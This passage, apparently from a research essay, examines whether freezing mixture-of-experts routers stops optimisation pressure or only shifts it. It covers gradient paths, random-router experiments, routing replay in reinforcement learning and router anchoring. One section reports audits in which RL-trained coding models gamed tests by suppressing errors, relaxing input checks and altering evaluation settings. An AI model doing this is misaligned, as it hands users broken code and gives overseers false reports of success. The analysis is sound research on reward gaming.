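Freezing a router only stops the optimiser from updating its weights. Backpropagation, which calculates how each part of a network affects the loss, still runs through the router to the hidden state and then into every trainable layer below.

The load-balancing loss N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ shows the path most clearly. The token counts fᵢ have no usable derivative, so, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes, the gradient flows only through the average probabilities Pᵢ. In a batch of B tokens, the derivative of this loss with respect to expert j's score on one token is

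sⱼ = (N/B) pⱼ (fⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the router gives expert j for that token. The value is positive for busy experts, so training lowers their scores, and negative for idle ones. A trainable router would respond by changing row rⱼ in proportion to sⱼ times the hidden state h. But h has a gradient too, Σⱼ sⱼrⱼ, which is there whether or not the rows can change.

The router in that example has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a batch contains only the token at (0.6, 0.5), expert 1 receives everything, so f = (1, 0). The router's probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.475, which makes s roughly (0.5, −0.5), and with these rows the gradient on h equals s. A step of size 0.2 against that gradient moves the hidden state to (0.5, 0.6), and the frozen router switches to expert 2. In a real network the optimiser can move h only by changing weights that also serve thousands of other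 tokens, so h follows the gradient less closely.

The task loss takes a similar path. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives its effect on the router's scores for a layer whose weights gⱼ sum to one over the chosen set of experts, S:

sⱼ = gⱼ (aⱼ − Σ_{e∈S} gₑaₑ)

Here aⱼ measures how far expert j's output points in the direction that raises the loss. Training raises the scores of chosen experts that do better than the weighted average and lowers the scores of those that do worse. The gradient then reaches the hidden state through the same sum, Σⱼ sⱼrⱼ. Experts outside S get a value of zero, so the task loss can push an expert out of the chosen set without any information about whether its replacement will be better. If the layer chooses a single expert and gives it a weight of exactly 1, the bracket is zero and the task loss cannot steer the choice. Switch Transformer-style layers keep a gradient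 by multiplying the expert's output by its probability among all the experts.

Under either loss the values sⱼ sum to zero, so any component shared by all the rows cancels out of the gradient on h. A router with very similar rows is therefore harder to steer. If the rows have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity c, the gradient is √(1 − c) times as large as it would be with orthogonal rows. Ahrac and colleagues found a similarity of 0.57 in one layer with a load-balancing loss and 0.13 without one, which give factors of about 0.66 and 0.93.

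A router is even harder to steer when one probability approaches 1, because sⱼ then approaches zero. *Why Routers Freeze* (Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara) shows that this can happen unintentionally. In the limit of very wide networks with standard scaling, router scores diverge after one step of feature learning, the gates saturate and the router's gradients vanish. A trainable router can therefore end up frozen, and the gradient through it into the hidden states it reads would fade for the same reason.

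A designer can block gradients from reaching the lower layers through the router by treating the router's input as a constant during backpropagation (a stop-gradient). This prevents training from steering the router's choices through that path, but the choices can still drift because the hidden state changes as the lower layers learn from gradients that pass through the experts and later layers.

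Drift can be large because each layer's experts help to produce the next router's input. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) examined two trained models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, and changed which experts handled a token in certain layers. In 91.5% of the joint interventions on Qwen and 83.5% of those on Gemma, a different set of experts was then selected in at least one later layer, although no router weight had changed. If every router in such a model were frozen, later selections would still depend on what the earlier experts compute, which changes during training.

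### Routers frozen at random initialisation

If the rest of a network can work around a frozen router, even a random one might be good enough. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) tested this in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, using a model based on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They gave every layer four experts and sent each token to two of them, so 182 million of the resulting model's 295 million parameters are active for any one token. They compared a learned router, a router frozen at its random starting weights, and a router given new random weights at every iteration.

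| Model | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Perplexity, Wikipedia in four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 22.63 | 9.91 |
| Router frozen at random initialisation | 22.69 | 9.81 |
| Router re-randomised at every iteration | 26.88 | 11.75 |
| Dense, 124 million parameters | 26.20 | 11.82 |
| Dense, 182 million parameters | 24.39 | 10.83 |
| Dense, 295 million parameters | 22.70 | 10.07 |

The third row shows that routing matters, despite the near-tie between the first two. Neither the frozen nor the re-randomised router has learned anything, and the models around them have the same experts. They differ only in whether the router stays the same function from one iteration to the next. A frozen router keeps sending similar hidden states to the same experts, which can specialise in them. With a re-randomised router, every expert has to handle every kind of token, and on OpenWebText the result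 was worse than the smallest dense model, which does less computation per token. For the rest of the network, it matters much more that the selector is consistent than that it is trained.

These were single runs on about 6 billion tokens, so we can't tell from a gap of 0.06 which of the two routers is better. The gap of more than four points to the third condition is much too large to dismiss as noise. *Self-Routing* found the same pattern with eight experts per layer. Perplexity on WikiText was 26.7 with a learned router, 27.0 with a frozen random one and 34.6 with fresh random scores at each pass, against 33.6 for a dense model.

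Fan and colleagues suggest that the embedding layers adapt to the frozen router, and take its good performance as support. That is plausible, but the router could perform well without such adaptation. Any fixed matrix, even a random one, gives similar vectors similar scores, so the experts would still receive fairly coherent shares of the text. Hash layers also do well with random assignments, which the model cannot learn to change. Retraining the frozen-router model with a stop-gradient at the router's input would separate the two explanations. If perplexity stayed near 22.7, the model would not have needed the adaptation.

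### What the router reads, the experts also read

Ahrac and colleagues derived that a router row and its expert's input weights receive updates along the same hidden states, so a token with a high router score should also produce a strong response in the expert. They tested this prediction in three trained models (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B), using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Higher scores went with stronger responses in all three, even though the router's score is not used to compute the response.

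They then intervened in OLMoE by removing the component along the router row from the experts' inputs, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights the same. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for control directions taken from the same experts. The experts therefore use the row's direction in their own computation, so a change in the hidden state along it can affect both which expert runs and what that expert does.

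Freezing the router breaks only one side of this coupling. The row stops accumulating tokens but the expert continues to, and the tokens it receives all score highly on that row. Its input weights should therefore still come to favour the row's direction. The expert is adapting to a fixed router, which under an ordinary language-modelling loss is specialisation. Ahrac and colleagues caution that decoupling a router from its experts may discard useful shared updates, though the small models of Fan and colleagues lost little from it.

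Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, go further and argue that specialisation belongs to the hidden states more than to the router. Their reasoning rests on the router being a linear map, P. For two hidden states h and h′, they prove that

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h − h′)‖

where Π keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary. The last term is small if those directions capture most of the variation. Tokens that are close together in the main directions must then get similar scores, and token pairs from five pretrained models fit this. The abstract calls similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert usage, which is too strong. The inequality gives only sufficiency, and the same measurements include many pairs of distant hidden states with similar scores.

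The inequality holds whether P is frozen or trained. Freezing P fixes how the router reads the hidden states, but training still determines how those states are arranged. Their arrangement also depends on context. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the word "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In the first layer, the word activates mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about programming, but the overlap shrinks in later layers.

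Their analysis of load balancing raises a more worrying possibility, that the router learns to ignore what all hidden states have in common. Suppose each hidden state is a shared vector μ plus an individual part. The shared part pushes every token towards the same experts, so a load-balancing loss favours a router P for which Pμ gives every expert the same score. With such a router, the shared part adds the same constant to every score and doesn't change which experts are chosen. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, the router suppresses the shared direction in deep layers. Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one, shows no sign of this, but it also used a different optimiser.

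A frozen router can no longer learn to ignore μ, so the load-balancing loss can fall only if the lower layers change μ or the individual parts of the hidden states. Those layers would then distort vectors that the attention heads and experts also use, to balance loads that a free router could have balanced by itself. This would be relocated proxy optimisation in the strict sense, although it would occur in the shared layers as well as the experts. A designer can avoid it by removing the load-balancing loss when freezing the router, as *StableMoE* does.

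### Evidence that training uses this path

None of these papers reports the direct test, which would be to freeze a router, add a load-balancing loss, and compare the experts' loads with and without a stop-gradient. *Self-Routing* comes closest. Its router has no weights and uses some of the hidden state's coordinates as the experts' scores, for example the last eight for eight experts. An added load-balancing loss can therefore act only through the layers that produce those coordinates.

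Adding that loss lowered validation loss from 2.838 to 2.833, compared with 2.842 to 2.821 for a learned router. An improvement of 0.005 is hard to distinguish from variation between random seeds. The comparison also omits the loads, so it does not show how well the loss evened them out. The experiment does show that the model remained usable under a loss that could only work by steering.

*Self-Routing* also looks for signs of steering by the task loss. In plots of the trained hidden states, the routing coordinates separate into regions belonging to different experts more clearly than randomly chosen coordinates do. The paper takes this to mean that training put routing information there. However, the contrast is partly a result of how the plots are made, because they colour each token by the expert it went to, and the routing coordinates alone determine that expert. A fairer control would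 colour each token in the plots of randomly chosen coordinates by whichever of those coordinates is largest.

In the same paper, without any load-balancing loss, the busiest of eight experts received on average 45.3% of assignments under a learned router and 44.9% under a frozen random one, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Loads can therefore become uneven without the router learning anything. The hidden states all share a direction, and nothing in a random matrix filters it out, so the router favours the experts whose rows happen to align with that direction.

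Another result from Ahrac and colleagues suggests that ordinary language-model pretraining gains only modestly from control over routing. They built a router that keeps, for each expert, a running average of the hidden states it has received, and sends new tokens to the experts with the closest averages. No gradient flows into its decisions, so the loss can neither train it nor steer it. Its training perplexity was 15.40, 2.6% higher than the best learned router's 15.01. The gap came mostly from rare tokens and tokens near the boundary between experts. Control over routing could improve a surrogate far more if the surrogate rewarded a particular routing pattern, and the path through the hidden states would then matter more too.

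Evidence from fine-tuning is also mixed. In a short reinforcement-learning run described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), restoring only the router's old weights undid most of the load imbalance, so the change was mostly in the router rather than in the hidden states. However, the router was trainable in that run, so training could alter the routing without changing the hidden states.

### Attention as a selector over positions

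Attention is another selector, found in every layer of a transformer. For each position in a text, it determines which earlier positions to copy information from. One weight matrix turns the hidden state at the current position into a query, and another turns the hidden state at each earlier position into a key. A softmax converts the products of the query with the keys into proportions, and the layer adds up the positions' value vectors in those proportions. The query and key matrices are the selector's weights, and the value vectors are its components.

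In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze this selector in two ways, one with frozen weights and the other with fixed assignments. Their Frozen-QK model keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. MixiT replaces the attention weights themselves with a fixed random matrix, so each position always draws on the earlier positions in the same proportions, whatever the text.

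The difference appears in tasks that need an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Given "7 blue 3 red 9 green 3", it should output "red". This usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector for "red" also records that a 3 came before. A head in the second layer uses the final 3 as a query, finds the position with that record and copies its token.

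| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated induction (k-hop) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| WikiText-103, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
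| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In the k-hop task, the model must apply induction several times in a row. In the string "adcada", one hop from the final "a" leads to "d", and a second leads to "c". Frozen-QK does this almost as well as the fully trained model, and Dong and colleagues show that it solves retrieval by forming the two-layer circuit described above. The random matrices define a fixed way of matching vectors, and the trainable layers learn to write information in forms that match. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of multi-head attention with frozen random query and key weights, followed by a trainable feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function of the preceding text on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem covers what such a layer can represent, but training will not necessarily find every such function.

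MixiT really fixes the selection, since its weights don't depend on which token is at which position, but this also prevents it from forming the circuit.

Freezing the query and key weights also reduces performance. Frozen-QK is already three points behind on retrieval with lists of up to 30 pairs, and as the lists grow longer its accuracy eventually falls faster than the fully trained model's. Log perplexity makes its gaps in language modelling look small, though Dong and colleagues call it competitive there. With natural logarithms, 2.78 and 3.07 correspond to perplexities of about 16 and 22, a difference of a third. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the difference is about 12%.

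In MixiT, where the selector really is fixed, each attention head has its own random pattern. Adding heads raised accuracy on the bracket task from 77.93% with 4 heads to 91.83% with 256. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the trainable feed-forward layers having more patterns to choose from. If they are right, some of the choosing has moved from the selector to these later layers, as the objection predicts. This did no harm here because training rewarded only correct answers.

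*Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) shows that such compensation depends on spare capacity. Bogoychev trained Turkish-to-English translation models with some parts frozen at their random initial values and scored them by BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Freezing all the attention weights, including the value weights, reduced the score from 24.3 to 22.3. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well reduced it to 4.4, although the embeddings could still train. The loss from freezing attention alone rose from 2 points to 3.4 in a smaller model, and to 3.1 in a version of the large model with feed-forward layers a quarter of the normal size. Bogoychev concludes that attention and feed-forward layers can largely compensate for each other if they are big enough. Whether proxy optimisation could move in the same way would presumably depend on capacity too, so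 small adapters around a frozen selector should leave less room for it than a fully trainable network.

All these models had random selectors from the start, so they had the whole of training to adapt to them. Someone using freezing as a safeguard would more likely freeze a trained selector before a short fine-tuning run. The lower layers would then have less time to adapt, but the selector would already read their hidden states well, so a small change in those states might be enough to redirect it.

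### Routing on the raw input

The alternative to freezing the selector's weights is to stop training from changing its input. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* does this for time-series forecasting and provides the best evidence here that closing a path can remove a harm instead of moving it. In its experiments, a router chooses among five small forecasting heads attached to MOMENT, a pretrained model, for each stretch of data. MOMENT first subtracts each stretch's mean and divides by its spread. After that, a calm stretch and a volatile one can look alike, so a router that reads MOMENT's hidden states lacks the information most useful for choosing a head.

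This router collapsed when some of MOMENT's layers were also trained. Routing entropy, which is 1.61 when all five heads get equal weight, fell to zero in 7 of 12 configurations and stayed below 0.55 in the rest. The favoured head's gradients also reshaped the shared layers to suit that head. Standard remedies such as load balancing closed only 10.9% of the accuracy gap to the method that worked.

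That method keeps MOMENT frozen and gives an 853-parameter router the original series, before normalisation. The heads can no longer change the router's input, and no head can change the shared layers to its own advantage. The mixture had a lower error than the best single head in all 54 comparisons, including some with MOMENT partly unfrozen. The forecasts should have got worse, not better, if the harmful pressure had simply moved into the heads.

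Most of the benefit seems to come from the raw input. With raw routing, freezing MOMENT completely gave the lowest error on four of six datasets. On one set of electricity-transformer readings, the error was 0.690 with MOMENT frozen and 0.749 with half its layers training. On weather data, freezing MOMENT gave a higher error (0.289) than training half its layers (0.256).

The result is only indirect evidence about frozen selectors, because the router trained throughout. Forecast error was both the training loss and the goal, so there was no proxy to exploit. The feedback loop also depended on MOMENT's particular kind of normalisation. Timer-XL, a forecasting model without it, had the same number of layers unfrozen and a router that read its hidden states, but its routing entropy stayed at 1.60 for 400 steps. MOMENT's fell to zero in about 40 steps.

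If a router read the raw input and its weights were also frozen, its assignments would be completely fixed but could still depend on context. For text, Grouter's stored decisions are the nearest equivalent.

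## Reinforcement learning with a frozen router

In the experiments so far, training rewarded accurate prediction, and the researchers judged the results by much the same standard. In reinforcement learning, the reward can differ more from what the designer wants. A designer who wants working programs may reward a model for passing a set of tests, but a program can pass the tests without working. Developers already freeze routers during reinforcement learning, but they do so to keep training stable, not to prevent reward gaming.

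### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of a passing program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token of a failing one gets about −0.58. Because all tokens in an answer get the same advantage, training also reinforces any bad coding habits in a passing program.

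Generating answers is expensive, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by a ratio:

w = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability under the model that wrote it)

A token whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1. The method limits the influence of ratios outside a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2.

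Mixtures of experts make this ratio erratic. In a dense model, a small change in the weights usually changes a token's probability slightly. In a mixture of experts, an equally small change can make the router choose a different expert, and the probability might drop from 0.50 to 0.20 even though the model has learned nothing about that token. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this router fluctuation and treats it as a main cause of instability.

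The router can also select different experts when no weight has changed. Developers usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. The two engines add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they add, the results differ slightly. If two experts are almost tied for the last place among those chosen, the rounding determines which one runs.

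Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often routers choose different experts in the training and inference engines in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine, then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers' choices differed. Because each token passes through 48 routers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two engines' predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was about 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model from the same family.

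No training took place during this measurement, so the router's weights did not change. The disagreement occurred even with identical weights, so freezing them during training cannot remove it.

### Replaying the routing

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Rollout Routing Replay. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine then has to use the same ones. The weight of expert i becomes

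gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if the inference engine chose expert i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is the score that the router gives the expert in the training engine.

Suppose a layer uses two experts per token. During generation, experts 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 1.001 and 1.000, so experts 1 and 2 run. In the training engine, rounding changes the scores to 2, 1.000 and 1.001. Without replay, experts 1 and 3 would run, and the update would change expert 3 based on a token it did not help generate. With replay, experts 1 and 2 run again, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

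Replay fixes the assignments for only one batch at a time. The scores still come from the current router, so the gradient reaches the router and its weights keep changing from batch to batch. Freezing instead keeps the weights constant for the whole run but lets the assignments differ between the two engines. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value, and slowed training by 3.45%.

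Even fixing the router's choices for one batch is difficult when answers are long. Some systems update the model partway through an answer, then resume with the new weights. The inference engine usually has to reprocess the first part of the answer before continuing, and may route it differently. That part then has two sets of recorded choices, one from the original generation and one from the reprocessing. Ma and colleagues show that a single training pass over the complete answer cannot match both.

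### A frozen router that still collapsed

Ma and colleagues also tested freezing the router. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for up to 180 steps on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using each batch of 2,048 answers for one update. Every five steps, they measured accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The table gives each run's best average.

| Method | Best average accuracy | Step of best result | Collapse |
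|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.69% | 100 | step 105 |
| GRPO, frozen router | 62.47% | 115 | about step 120 |
| GRPO, importance-sampling correction | 69.22% | 170 | none |
| GRPO, replay | 70.73% | 180 | none |
| GRPO, correction and replay | 69.17% | 175 | none |

Freezing the router may have delayed the collapse by 15 steps, but each method was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the collapse involves the model's parameters as a whole, not just a malfunction of the router.

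The replay run is hard to reconcile with an explanation that a critic of frozen selectors might give for the frozen run's failure, that the pressure to earn reward went into the experts and ruined them because the router could not change. The replay run used the same reward and left the experts trainable, so the three premises of the objection held there as much as in the frozen run. If the experts had destroyed the model in the frozen run by gaming the reward, recording their routing should not have saved it in the replay run.

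Numerical mismatch is a better explanation, because an importance-sampling correction also prevented the collapse in this model without changing the routing. The correction reweights each token's update to account for the difference between the two engines' probabilities, with the weight capped at 2. In a version that Ma and colleagues had first fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correction only delayed the collapse from step 60 to step 105, while replay again prevented it. Replay should work more reliably because it removes much of the mismatch at its source.

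The mismatch also grew as the runs failed. After 60 steps of plain GRPO on the fine-tuned model, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Mismatch is the most likely cause of the frozen-router run's collapse, but this is unproven because Ma and colleagues don't report the same measurement for that run. Training with both a frozen router and replay would test this explanation. If mismatch was the cause, the new run should get well past step 120.

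The training task also offers few opportunities for gaming. A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, but it can't easily earn reward for a wrong answer if the checker compares answers with the correct ones. Proxy optimisation would raise the training reward while accuracy on new problems fell. The frozen run's accuracy did fall, but without its reward curve there is no way to tell gaming from a general breakdown.

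### Router freezing in MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6*, also from Xiaomi, describes freezing much more favourably. Its larger model has 1.02 trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, eight of which handle each token. The developers compared two reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in whether the router was trained, and measured how evenly one layer spread tokens across its experts.

| Expert load in the measured layer | Start of run, trainable router | Step 20, trainable router | Frozen router |
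|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.78 | 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Busiest expert, relative to average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
| Experts with under a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their average. A value of 2.0 would result if a fifth of the experts shared all the tokens equally and the rest received none. The training objective would normally do little to oppose a drift toward such imbalance. *ReLibra* (2026) explains that developers usually remove load-balancing mechanisms for reinforcement learning because pretraining has already shaped the experts.

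When the developers took the model from step 20 and restored its router's weights from before reinforcement learning, most of the imbalance disappeared and benchmark performance did not change. They therefore froze the router for their main runs.

The two Xiaomi results are easier to reconcile because *MiMo-V2.6* used replay in training. Ma and colleagues froze the router without replay, and performance collapsed. The MiMo run with a trainable router presumably had replay, but its loads still became badly uneven. The main MiMo runs used both replay and a frozen router.

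The run lengths also differ. The published timeline for the main MiMo runs covers 30 steps, fewer than Ma and colleagues' frozen run completed before it collapsed. But each MiMo step uses about 25,000 answers, 12 times as many as a step in Ma and colleagues' run, so 30 steps use about 750,000 answers, compared with about 246,000 before that run collapsed. MiMo's answers are also much longer, and the optimisers differ. The MiMo result is good evidence that a frozen router can remain stable through a large amount of training, but it doesn't show what would happen over a hundred or more updates.

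Freezing the router did not keep the loads even within every piece of a batch. Some of the main runs' interruptions occurred when a group of experts on one processor received over 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory, even though the full batch was fairly well balanced. A small group of similar texts could cause this if the router sent their tokens to the same few experts.

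### What restoring the old router tells us

Removing the drifted router after 20 steps did not hurt performance, so the experts were evidently not closely fitted to it. Xu, Hu and colleagues caused spikes in the loss when they scrambled the routing late in pretraining, but the MiMo developers put back a router that the experts had trained with for some 30 trillion tokens. The 20 steps of reinforcement learning added only about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2%, so the experts probably still fitted the old router.

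The test also suggests that the router held little optimisation that freezing could relocate. The model kept whatever it had gained on the benchmarks by step 20 when the router went back to its old weights. Those gains must have been in the experts and the shared layers, although the router had been free to change. Freezing the router from the start would then have moved little of that learning. The same may be true of any proxy optimisation, in which case it would have been in the experts and shared layers even without freezing.

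This last step is less secure, because the drifted router might have raised the training reward in ways that benchmark scores don't reflect. The developers could check by running the step-20 model on its training tasks with each router in turn. If the reward was lower with the old router, the drifted router had been contributing to it, and the next question would be whether that contribution was worth having.

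*MiMo-V2.6* reports evidence of proxy optimisation, but it comes from audits rather than the router comparison. Most of the training tasks involve coding, and the audits found that models trained only to pass tests increasingly resorted to workarounds. They wrote code that suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks, or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Such changes can raise the pass rate while making the program worse. If the audited models followed the standard MiMo recipe, their routers were frozen, so freezing the router does not prevent this behaviour. The audits did not compare frozen with trainable routers, so they cannot show whether freezing made it more common.

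A better reward helped. The developers added a grading model that compares all the attempts at a task, inspects the code and ranks the passing solutions by quality. Training then gives more credit to the better ones. If the grader confirms that a program relied on a leaked answer, the program receives no reward. Models trained this way tended to write smaller changes that stayed within the task. The new reward brings the surrogate closer to the objective, which addresses the first premise of the objection, and it acts on the experts, shared layers and router alike.

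### Three ways to hold the routing still

Zhang and colleagues compared freezing the router with two forms of replay, training a small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model had 385 million parameters and eight experts per layer, one of which handled each token. One form of replay copied the old model's router scores into the current model, which fixed both the choice of experts and their weights but gave the router no gradient. The other reused only the old model's choice of experts, and the current router computed its own scores. None of the three methods made training stable enough.

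This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' success with replay, but the results probably differ because the two groups replayed different routing decisions. Zhang and colleagues based their versions on an earlier method, which records the routing when the training engine first recomputes the probabilities of a finished answer. As Ma and colleagues point out, that method corrects for changes in the model between updates but not for differences between the engines. The small model may also behave differently from one with 30 billion parameters.

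Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the router free and giving less weight to tokens whose routing has changed. For each token they compute

γ = exp(−average |log r_new − log r_old|)

where r_old and r_new are the router's probabilities for an expert before and after the update, and the average covers all layers and all the experts that the old model used. If every one of those probabilities has halved, γ is 0.5 and the token counts half as much. If only one layer out of 48 has changed in this way, γ is about 0.99. A floor keeps tokens from losing nearly all their influence.

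They treat γ as a constant when computing gradients. When they let the gradient pass through it, the small model collapsed after about 40 steps. They attribute the collapse to extra variance, but safeguards of this kind also carry another risk, because training can optimise a measure of routing change once the gradient passes through it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, their method brought Qwen3-30B-A3B to an average of 77.1%, compared with 71.5% for GRPO and 74.2% before any reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement over GRPO doesn't depend on γ, since two rival methods that don't account for routing reached 76.4%. Both take the geometric mean of the token ratios over an answer, which reduces the effect of a jump in any single ratio. In an answer of 100 tokens where one ratio is 10 and the others are 1, the geometric mean is only 1.02. The large gain from this simple change to the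 averaging is further evidence that noise in the ratios causes much of the instability.

### Anchoring the router to its old weights

A less strict option than freezing the router is to let it train while pulling it back towards its original behaviour. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Router Prior Bias* using supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. That setting has no reward to game, but the results are relevant to how strictly a designer should control a router.

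The paper's main method first records the average probability that the original router gives each expert over a question and over its answer. During fine-tuning, it adds a bonus to the scores of the experts that the original router preferred. At the standard strength, an expert with an average probability of 0.04 gets a bonus about 1.4 higher than one with 0.01. The bonus disappears after training. A second method adds a penalty for moving the router's weights from their original values. The table gives results for Moonlight-16B-A3B, averaged over nine benchmarks.

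| Control of the router | After mathematics fine-tuning | After code fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 33.3 |
| Load-balancing loss | 20.6 | 34.0 |
| Bonus for originally preferred experts | 28.3 | 39.6 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 27.7 | 39.4 |
| Forced choice of originally preferred experts | 24.1 | 31.5 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a designer should encourage the inherited routing rather than force it, since forcing it did much worse. That conclusion doesn't extend to freezing. The forced version sends every token in a question or answer to the same six experts, whereas a frozen router still chooses experts separately for each token. Their comparison doesn't include an ordinary frozen router.

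The penalty method is a better guide, because an infinitely strong penalty would freeze the router. Making the penalty 100 times stronger changed the mathematics score from 27.4 to 27.7 and the code score from 40.4 to 39.4. The weaker settings had only one run each, so even the one-point drop may be noise. The scores in this range give no sign that performance falls sharply as the router approaches a complete freeze.

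The benefit of anchoring also depends on the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two soft methods and unanchored training scored almost the same after mathematics fine-tuning. After code fine-tuning, unanchored training was slightly ahead, at 64.1 against 63.9 and 63.1 for the soft methods.

A router with frozen weights can still choose different experts if the hidden states it receives change. After code fine-tuning with the penalty, only 48.6% of the experts chosen for a token were ones the original model would have chosen, compared with 48.2% without any anchoring. If the penalty kept the router's weights close to their old values, the hidden states must have caused most of these changes, and a frozen router would have allowed them too. Lee and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, so this is an inference, but it suggests that freezing a router might preserve only about half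 of its choices.

They also found that a plausible measure of preserved routing can mislead. They grouped experts that often work on the same tokens and compared the groups before and after fine-tuning, with a score of 1 meaning identical groups. The soft bonus scored 0.631 on mathematics. A control that scrambled the experts' identities and then forced the scrambled choices scored slightly higher, at 0.642, even though its benchmark average had fallen to 3.6.

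### When the reward stops rising

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) describe a case where blocking optimisation pressure in one part of a system did not shift it to another. They extend a 7-billion-parameter language model by training a separate expert for each new subject and then combining the experts in one model. While training each expert, they keep a frozen copy of the original feed-forward network beside it to preserve the model's existing abilities.

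Earlier work on pretraining had also frozen all the layers that the experts share, including attention and the embeddings. When Morrison and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward curve stayed flat, even though the new expert was trainable and was trained on the same reward as before. With the shared layers trainable, reinforcement learning raised the expert's average on two mathematics benchmarks from 41.9 to 55.8. Morrison and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has to change behaviour throughout the network, including what the model attends to, and that the feed-forward experts alone cannot make up for frozen attention.

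With a flat reward, hardly any proxy optimisation can have taken place. The pressure remained, but the expert could not respond to it effectively. The objection's third premise was false for this system, even though the expert had plenty of trainable parameters.

The freeze blocked useful learning just as completely, and it covered far more than a selector, including attention's value weights, the embeddings and the output layer. Some of the damage from freezing these occurs because the model cannot learn new tokens. In supervised training on tool use, an expert with frozen embeddings and output layer could not learn the new special tokens that mark a tool call, so it scored 20.3, compared with 46.4 when both were trainable and 19.6 before training. Morrison and colleagues train the combined model's router only after merging the experts, so the flat reward does not show the effect of freezing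 a router.

Freezing a router alone has a much smaller effect on learning. Ma and colleagues' frozen run reached a slightly higher accuracy than their unfrozen one before both collapsed, and the frozen MiMo run's benchmark scores rose normally. The rest of the network could evidently still learn from the reward, and could presumably learn to exploit a flawed one too, as the coding workarounds suggest. Freezing more of the network could prevent that, but Morrison and colleagues' result shows that a large enough freeze also prevents the intended learning. None of these experiments used a reward with a known flaw to test whether an intermediate freeze would stop the exploitation without preventing the intended learning.

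## Fine-tuning safety-trained models while preserving their routing

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Customers then often fine-tune these models on their own examples, using a loss that measures how well the model imitates the examples but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. Refusal is therefore an external measure that can get worse while the surrogate loss improves. The comparisons of frozen and trainable routers in reinforcement learning had no such measure.

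Fine-tuning can weaken refusal in two ways. If some of the examples answer harmful requests, lowering the loss directly trains the model to comply, which is clearly proxy optimisation. If all the examples are harmless, the loss doesn't favour harmful answers, so any weakening of refusal is a side effect and less clearly proxy optimisation.

### Safety routing drift

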